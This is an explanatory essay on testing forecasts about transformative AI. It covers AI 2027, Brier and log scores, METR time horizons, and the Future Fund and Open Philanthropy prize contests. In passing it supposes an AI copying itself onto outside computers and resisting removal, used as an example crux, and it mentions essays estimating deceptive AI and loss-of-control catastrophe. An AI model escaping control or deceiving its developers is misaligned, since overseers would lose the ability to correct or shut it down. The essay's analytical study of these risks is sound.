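# Prizes, open critique and the testing of forecasts about transformative AI

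## What it means to test a forecast or a scenario

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Informed people disagree about whether it is a year or several decades away, and about whether its arrival would go well. Since 2022, several organisations that publish forecasts about it have invited outsiders to criticise their work. Some paid for arguments that changed their minds. Others offered money to people who found errors, took bets against their own predictions, or asked critics to write alternative scenarios.

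An invitation like that is useful only if people can tell when a critic has won. This is difficult because most claims about future AI are either probabilities or long stories, and a single event rarely settles whether either is right.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, made of many linked claims. The best-known scenario in this field is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented it as one of many possible futures, but wanted it to be concrete enough that anyone could check years later whether they or their opponents had been right.

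Detail does make a story easier to check. "AI will strain relations between the great powers" can hardly fail. "China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027", which is roughly what happens in AI 2027, certainly can. But each added claim is also one more thing that can go wrong. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is then

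0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader can find every step likely and should still bet against the story.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each is estimated on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. If each step is instead estimated on its own at 80%, multiplying is correct only when the steps are independent. Steps in an AI scenario usually share a cause, such as fast technical progress, so they tend to happen or fail together. In the extreme case where they always do, the whole scenario has an 80% chance. A critic who multiplies ten separate estimates may therefore underestimate the scenario's probability, so it matters which kind of estimate the critic used.

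It also makes little sense to grade a scenario on whether all of it came true. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%, but the expected number is eight and the chance of at least seven is about 88%. Grading each claim separately is much more informative.

Intuition is a poor guide here because people readily break the conjunction rule of probability, which is that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" in that place, so the "ing" count cannot be larger, but the median guesses were 13.4 for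 "ing" and 4.7 for "n". In their most famous problem, they described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The subjects included doctoral students with advanced training in probability and decision theory.

They attribute this to people judging probability by how well a description fits a mental picture or how easily an example comes to mind. Extra detail can make a description fit the picture better, even though fewer cases match it. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this to futurists, whose readers would benefit from counting the details in each prediction.

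In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, a main author of AI 2027, explained that the team tried to get the high-level points right and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the story's AIs end up with. Lifland also said that a story built by choosing the most likely outcome each month will contain too few drastic events. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought that AI 2027 had probably erred in that direction, though including more wild events would have given critics more to criticize.

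### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work, though each project defines it differently. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no single observation can refute "there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2027", because that forecast allows both for AGI arriving by then and for it not arriving.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be refutable, recognized in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that logic alone cannot refute a claim about probability. The statement that a coin lands heads half the time is logically consistent with any finite run of tosses, even a thousand heads in a row. Popper therefore proposed a rule of method: scientists should agree to treat a very improbable deviation as a refutation if they can reproduce it.

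Forecasters of AI cannot meet that condition, because the year 2027 happens only once. A single outcome can strictly refute only probabilities of 0% and 100%, and statisticians have long advised against using either for matters of fact, because no evidence could then change the forecaster's mind.

Two substitutes remain. One is to collect many forecasts by the same person and see how they do on average. Someone who assigns 4% to each of fifty events should see about two of them happen, and if ten happen, bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation. This works less well for AI than for elections, because most of the questions depend on the overall pace of progress, and a forecaster who misjudges that pace will get many of them wrong at once. The other substitute is to compare two forecasts and ask which did better, rather than whether either was wrong.

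### Scores and likelihood ratios

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

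Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its slope as p changes is 2(p − q). The slope is zero only at p = q, so reporting a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse. The expected logarithmic score is also best at p = q.

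Now take an event that a sceptic put at 4% and a believer put at 40%.

| | Sceptic (4%) | Believer (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −3.22 | −0.92 |
| Logarithmic score if it does not | −0.04 | −0.51 |

If the event happens, neither forecast was strictly wrong, since 4% events occur one time in 25. But the event was ten times as probable on the believer's account as on the sceptic's, and this factor of ten is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A bystander who trusted the two equally should now favour the believer's account by 10 to 1. One who began at 20 to 1 for the sceptic should still favour the sceptic, by 2 to 1. People with different starting points can therefore agree completely about the strength of the evidence and still disagree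 about the conclusion.

Had the event not happened, the ratio would have been 96% to 60%, or 1.6 in the sceptic's favour. It takes about five such outcomes, on separate questions, to cancel one surprise that favours the other side by ten to one. The fact that nothing dramatic has happened yet is therefore evidence for the sceptic, but usually weak evidence.

The two scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. A bolder sceptic who said 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than 0.92. The logarithmic score would fall to −6.9, and the likelihood ratio in the believer's favour would be 400. The logarithmic score is more informative here because so much of the argument over AI risk is about whether a probability is small or tiny.

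In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than 4% to AI speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. They then estimated that a new outside study of the AI company Anthropic implied a speedup of 1.7 times, and they shortened their forecasts within days. Calculating a likelihood ratio from this miss requires a rival model and the probability it had assigned to the same outcome beforehand.

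### Time horizon, uplift and the milestones

Most of the measurable claims in this debate rest on two quantities, and both are easy to misread.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers first time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. Then they run an AI on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes, which can be written as

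probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is simply the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter. With β = 1 it would be a quarter as long. A horizon of ten hours says nothing about how long the AI itself takes, and it doesn't mean that the AI can do any ten-hour job.

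As of 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven.

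Measured time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on research tasks inside the company succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A success rate of about half at around three hours is far short of a 27-hour horizon. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures are hard to dismiss, but the success rate on the shorter tasks also doubled in seven months, which does not suggest a stall. At the least, a forecast about "the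 time horizon" has to name the task set and the success rate.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If engineers with AI finish in one week what would otherwise take two, coding uplift is 2. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to prefer basing predictions on uplift rather than the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a similar complaint about the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one uncertain setting for how the horizon trend bends could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

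Uplift has its own trouble, which is that people cannot agree on its present value. In the simplest version of the August model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of full coding automation:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift at automation − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at automation, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing the current uplift to 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a study of developers (and thought too low), moves the date to spring 2029. Changing it to 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, moves it to autumn 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls in October claimed speedups of up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The answers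 took little effort, and making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The AI Futures Project uses a sequence of named milestones. The original AI 2027 used Superhuman Coder, and the group's later model, described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), introduced Automated Coder.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | An AI does any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |
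| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

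Takeoff is the period between automated coding and superintelligence, when AI does the research and progress speeds up. SC and AC are similar but distinct tests, so a date for one does not convert directly into a date for the other.

### What makes a claim testable

A claim that outsiders can test has defined terms, a date, public data, a stated probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Someone must also hold a rival view that predicts something else. As an invented example, a forecaster might give a 45% probability that METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 300 hours for a public model by 31 December 2027. The figure will be near 350 hours by then if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but would be near 100 at the old pace of doubling every seven months. Anyone who expects a return to the old pace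 should be willing to state a much lower probability.

Most claims in circulation are hard to test in some respect, often because their terms are ambiguous. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi lists what people may mean by "timelines", including the arrival of an AI with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions stop mattering, and everyone's death. These could be years apart. When Lifland wrote in November of a worry that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean gradual disempowerment.

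If a prediction has no date, its defenders can always say "not yet". The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged the ones on software engineering much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Because that guess has a number and a date, it can be compared with METR's figure in late November, which was 27 hours. The comparison is rough, because the tasks had changed in between.

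The milestones' resolution criteria are hard to apply. AC depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, but no company faces that choice, and outsiders can't observe its preferences. Surveys can approximate them. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of team headcount, which gives some measure of the remaining distance to AC. The AI Futures Project has used time horizon as a proxy, but the threshold can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for AC from three years to one after a new model impressed him. That may well have been right, but it changed the test for any critic who had planned to wait for a three-year horizon.

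Even an exact criterion is of little use when the data are private. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics are frustrated because they cannot judge how convincing the withheld data are. The same study produced the "less than 4%" surprise, which moved several prominent forecasts, and the public has to take it largely on METR's word.

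Public data can also be a poor test of a forecast. A measure may change after someone has forecast it, as when METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 in January. A measure may also be too noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6, which had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. That range is too wide to settle a bet on whether the true figure was above or below 20 hours.

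Some claims give a date but no probability. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, said in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. That could mean 5% or 40%, which would be scored very differently. When Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced their scenario on a discussion forum in 2025, they hoped that it would "rhyme with reality", but that phrase is too vague to determine what would count as failure.

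The requirement people most often forget is that a test needs a rival view. Naam and the AI Futures Project both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record score would have a likelihood ratio near 1 and would not help decide between them. A much better question for comparing their views is what the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks inside OpenAI will be a year from now.

### Modal years, conditions and early signs

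The modal year for an event is the year in which it is most likely to happen. The median year is the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be far apart for AI milestones, because a milestone might come soon and cannot come before now, but might also take many decades.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years or never. The modal year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, though both describe the same belief. The forecaster thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not arrive in the modal year. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC also had a long tail, with a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070.

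The title of AI 2027 caused a good deal of confusion on this point. In November 2025 its authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference affects how strongly the absence of AGI by the end of 2027 would count against a forecast. The invented forecaster above gave a 26% chance of AGI by then. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio favours a sceptic who gave 2% over this forecaster by 98 to 74, or about 1.3 to 1. Against a forecaster whose median was 2027, the ratio would be about 2 to 1.

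Many of these forecasts are also conditional, so their probabilities apply only if a stated condition holds. The AI Futures Project's current dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a sensible way to separate a technical question from a political one, but it can make the forecast impossible to grade. If companies or governments do slow down, the forecast is void, whatever would have happened otherwise, and someone has to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial". The group is itself campaigning for a slowdown, which would prevent anyone from grading its forecast. It helps if forecasters also state a probability for the condition. If they give the condition an 80% chance, and the event a 60% chance when the condition holds, they are committed to a probability of at least 48% overall.

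Forecasters can't wait decades to see whether a forecast was right, so they look for leading indicators, early and measurable events that rival views of the later future predict differently. The ideal is a crux, a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people closer together. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. They consider whether, by 2030, some AI will copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal for a month. Ana thinks this has a one-in-three chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 40% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it did not. Ben thinks it has a 3% chance, and would raise his estimate to 25% if it happened and lower it to about 0.3% if not. The gap between their estimates would shrink from 19 percentage points to 15 if it happened and to about 10 if it did not.

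Such questions are hard to find. Ben may also expect the early event but deny that it has anything to do with catastrophe. If so, the event would change Ana's forecast of catastrophe but not Ben's.

### Four ways to invite rebuttal

In a persuasion prize, a funder announces its probabilities and offers money for the arguments that shift them, or shift them most. The funder can award the prize before the outcome is known, which is a large advantage when the event is decades away. The drawback is that the funder is both the judge and the one to be persuaded. If no entry changes the funder's mind, outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was sound or the funder was stubborn.

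Error bounties are narrower. The forecaster pays for specific mistakes, such as a wrong fact, a broken formula or a bug in the code, and both sides can usually agree on whether the mistake is real. Correcting even many of these mistakes may not change the forecast's conclusion, and a forecast without any can still be badly wrong, because the weak point is often an assumption that no one can show to be a mistake.

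A bet is settled by the outcome itself. A sceptic who gives an event a 4% chance and a believer who gives it 40% could agree that the believer stakes $20 and the sceptic $80. The believer would expect to gain 0.4 × $80 − 0.6 × $20 = $20 on average, and the sceptic 0.96 × $20 − 0.04 × $80 = $16. Since both expect to profit, a refusal suggests that the person refusing doesn't quite hold the stated view, doubts the resolution criterion, or would rather not tie up the money. A pessimist who wins a bet on disaster may not survive to collect, so the usual solution is for the sceptic to pay the pessimist now and for the pessimist to pay back more later if the disaster hasn't happened.

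A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so testing a scenario this way requires an alternative, which most criticism doesn't offer. AI 2027 called for rival scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones, alongside offers of bounties and bets. Writing a better scenario is much harder than calling one implausible, and the same arithmetic applies to the rival. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. Until events can be checked, judges can reward only plausibility, which Tversky and Kahneman found people misjudge when a story has a lot of detail. A rival scenario is useful as a test only where it disagrees with the original about something that will be visible fairly soon.

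## Prizes for changing a funder's probabilities, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022 the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, gave two reasons for the AI Worldview Prize. The fund's plan to spend hundreds of millions of dollars depended on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had barely examined, and the fund wanted a bold test of prizes as a way to buy knowledge. Beckstead strongly suspected that AI was a sideshow, that it deserved even more attention, or that the fund was right about much of it but should be working on entirely different aspects of the problem.

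### The Future Fund's thresholds

The fund published its probabilities for three claims and the levels an entrant would have to move them to. For this contest, AGI meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such an AI would. The first four columns of the table give the fund's terms, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Threshold | Prize | Confidence needed in a decisive argument | Likelihood ratio needed |
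|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | $500,000 | 50% | 2.3 |
| | | 45% | $500,000 | 31% | 3.3 |
| | | below 3% | $1.5 million | 85% | 8.1 |
| | | above 75% | $1.5 million | 69% | 12 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | $500,000 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | $500,000 | 53% | 2.3 |
| | | 35% | $500,000 | 24% | 3.1 |
| | | below 3% | $1.5 million | 80% | 5.7 |
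| | | above 75% | $1.5 million | 71% | 17 |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, intended as fair betting odds at which the fund would be about equally willing to take either side.

A decisive argument is one that, if sound, makes the event impossible (or certain, for the upward thresholds). Suppose an essay describes an obstacle that would make AGI by 2043 impossible. A judge who accepts the argument with confidence c, and otherwise keeps the old estimate, now believes

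0.20 × (1 − c)

This falls to 3% only if the judge is 85% confident that the argument is right (1 − c = 0.15). Few arguments about the next twenty years of technology and politics deserve that much confidence.

Most arguments are not decisive. If the obstacle would only cut the chance of AGI by 2043 to 5%, even certainty that it exists can't bring the estimate down to 3%, and reaching the $500,000 threshold of 10% takes 67% confidence. More confidence is also needed if the judge had already considered the obstacle. Suppose a judge already saw a 20% chance of an obstacle that would rule out AGI by 2043, and included this in an overall estimate of 20% for AGI. That judge must believe that AGI has a 25% chance without the obstacle, so getting to 3% takes 88% confidence that the obstacle exists.

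Trevor Klee, a contestant, argued that a public backlash after an accident, or the military taking an interest, would probably stop AGI from arriving by 2043, and that Beckstead's 20% should therefore fall below 2%. In the comments, an employee of the FTX Foundation calculated that this required about a 95% chance that such an incident would come before AGI, and about a 95% chance that it would then prevent AGI by 2043. The combined probability is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), which would reduce 20% to just under 2%. Klee agreed with the summary, and added that it assumed Beckstead had previously given such incidents no weight.

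An entrant could also combine several weaker arguments. Three independent pieces of evidence that each halved the odds of AGI by 2043 would together divide those odds by eight, almost enough for the top prize.

Some commenters on the announcement disliked having thresholds at all. Thresholds gave an author with evidence on both sides a reason to present only one, and two essays that each moved the fund halfway might earn much less than one that moved it all the way. The rules let the fund pay for intermediate shifts and split prizes, but only at its discretion. One commenter proposed paying a fixed sum per bit of information, which means per doubling or halving of the odds. The fund's schedule was close to that, offering about $430,000 per halving for an essay that lowered the fund's probability to 10% and $500,000 per halving for one that lowered it to 3%. Another commenter replied that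 small shifts are worth disproportionately little, because a shift a tenth as large redirects a tenth as much money and improves the use of each redirected dollar by about a tenth as much, so it has about 1% of the value. Beckstead preferred to reward large changes because they have clearer consequences for grants and are easier to recognize.

Several would-be entrants did not know which points would change the fund's mind. One pointed out that academics had already reviewed some of the reports that Beckstead relied on, and several had disagreed strongly. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". If those reviews had not persuaded the fund, it was hard to see what a new essay should do differently. Others replied that the reviews were milder than this suggested, and that some objected mainly to false precision.

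The large prizes also excluded arguments that could have mattered just as much to a funder, such as that the risk was real but money would do little to reduce it. One commenter thought it would be very hard to lower the fund's probability from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change its estimate of the cost of solving the problem by a factor of ten, which would have the same effect on the value of a grant. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge cleanly.

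Smaller prizes did not depend on the thresholds. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and the same amount for a standard critique of its position. It promised at least $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of the next three to ten.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, seven weeks after the prize announcement. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes.

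### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), another large funder of AI safety work, announced that it would run a successor to the prize. It published the rules in March 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It accepted essays first published on or after the day the Future Fund announced its prize, partly so that people who had already started work could submit it. The prizes totalled $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

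Each essay had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that, given AGI by 2070, loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe. There were no thresholds. An essay could inform a judge by changing their central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution, or by clarifying a concept or crux in a way that made it clearer what research to do next. Changing beliefs counted for 67% of the mark and clarifying concepts for 33%.

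The judges were an anonymous panel of employees who disagreed widely. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which were also the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds. Their estimates for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that persuaded the most worried judge to move to the middle of the panel would have contained nothing new for the least worried judge, so it is hard to say what "changing the funder's mind" would have meant.

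Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay on interest rates, and to Quintin Pope for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive AI by default below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who used reference classes to estimate AI risk. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates for an essay on uncertainty in risk estimates.

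The judges did not endorse everything in these essays, and often found some of an essay's arguments much more convincing than others. Sometimes they liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners.

### Interest rates as evidence about AGI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from a standard equation in macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule:

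r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate; ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead; σ is how much they care about keeping their consumption steady over time; and g is economic growth. People who expect AI to soon make them rich or kill them have less reason to save. When they save less, there is less money to lend and r rises. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, if growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the real rate rises from 3% to 31%.

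The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero in March. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone could expect to profit by betting that rates would rise.

They also offered evidence for the mechanism. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, although they warned that these data points overlap and are not independent. They found almost no direct evidence on how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates, so they relied on evidence of how individuals respond to their own risk of death. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30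 percentage points less likely to finish college.

What this can test depends on the size of the effect. Suppose there is a probability π that savings become worthless, through extinction or unlimited abundance, before a bond matures in T years. The bond is then worth 1 − π times its value without that risk, so its annual yield is higher by about −ln(1 − π)/T.

| Chance before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
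|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

By the same formula, Beckstead's 20% by 2043 would have added about 1.1 percentage points to a 20-year rate, even if AGI made savings worthless. Other causes can easily move rates that much. The 30-year real rate rose from −0.42% in December 2021 to 1.40% a year later, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, according to its monthly data in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. Low rates were therefore good evidence that investors did not expect AGI within a few years, but they revealed little about whether investors gave it a 5% or a 20% chance over two decades.

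Even investors who expect AGI might not push interest rates up, because a bet on it ties up their money until they are dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. They can gain only if other investors adopt their view before then.

Rates have risen a lot since the contest. The 30-year real rate averaged 2.73% in May 2026. The market column *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026) put it at about 3.5% in early October and took this as a sign that investors expected strong growth. The German investor site's report *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives 3.19% for 23 November, and 2.78% for the 10-year rate. Anyone who followed the essay's second reading and bet on rising rates has been right so far, whatever caused the rise. If the whole rise in the 30-year rate since December 2022 came from a growing chance of a world in which savings are worthless, that chance would have gone up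 by about 40 percentage points.

Hardly anyone thinks that AI explains most of the recent rise in long-term yields. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth, or about 14% of the rise, to expectations of faster growth. Halperin said in March, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the increase since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy. Halperin added that rates were the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what they would be if investors expected growth of 30% a year, and that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to see in interest rates.

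A sharper test is how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The essay's logic implies that they should rise if good news about AI progress raises expected growth or expected danger. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier.

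Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in four estimates of the long-run real rate during three-day windows around AI releases. Such estimates have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the AI windows. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

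Economists have several explanations for the falls. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, a typical release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Alternatively, AI may shift wealth to people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with unequal investors in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

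These results are stronger evidence against the link between AGI and interest rates than against either view of when AGI will arrive. If faster AI progress can push rates down, a low rate does not show that investors expect slow progress. A narrower claim still holds, that a 10-year real rate near 2.8% is hard to reconcile with most investors expecting explosive growth or extinction within ten years, unless the unequal-investor model is roughly correct. Supporters of the original argument should now be willing to predict that yields will rise around major AI news, and to treat further falls as evidence against the argument.

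### Uncertainty about each step

Bates's essay was an entry in the earlier contest, and EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists it with the date 18 October. The essay criticized risk estimates that break a catastrophe into steps, assign each step a best-guess probability and multiply the probabilities. Bates argued that each guess is very uncertain and that forecasters should carry that uncertainty through the multiplication.

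Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires four steps, and that each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. The best guess for each is 50%, and multiplying the best guesses gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But there are sixteen equally likely combinations of the true values. In one the risk is 66%, in four it is 7%, and in the other eleven it is below 1%. The median risk is 0.8%. Someone with these beliefs should think that the world is probably quite safe, with a small chance that it is extremely dangerous.

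The average over all sixteen combinations is still exactly 6.25%, however, and the average, not the median, is the right number for a bet or for deciding how much a reduction in risk is worth. If the uncertainties are linked, the average goes up, reaching about 33% in the extreme case where the four steps are either all at 10% or all at 90%. So uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself make catastrophe less probable, and an argument of this kind should not have moved the Future Fund's betting odds towards a threshold. It fit Open Philanthropy's rules much better, since they rewarded changes to the shape of a distribution.

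Finding out which kind of world this is therefore becomes very valuable. In the example, learning that one step has a probability of 90% raises the total risk to 11.25%, and learning that it has a probability of 10% lowers it to 1.25%. This also suggests a test of whether the steps really are this uncertain and independent. If they are, evidence on an early step, such as whether companies can reliably detect deception in their models, should change informed people's overall estimates by large factors without changing their estimates of the other steps. If people instead revise every step in the same direction, the steps share a cause and the low median is much less reassuring.

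### Priors from reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Freitas-Groff used such classes to set prior probabilities for an AI catastrophe or takeover before considering any detailed story of how one might happen. The approach is attractive because vivid detail does not raise the prior, and because forecasters of more ordinary events often do well by starting from how frequently similar events have happened.

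Choosing the reference class is difficult. A common rule for small samples estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of times it happened in n cases. Suppose one person compares AGI with 30 major technologies, none of which ended humanity, and gets 1/32, or about 3%. Another compares it with 20 cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one, counts 4 disasters, and gets 5/22, or about 23%. (Both sets of counts are invented.) If the two then agree on evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of danger, the first person's estimate rises to 24% and the second's to 75%. The first class is also biased, because nobody would have survived to count a technology that ended humanity.

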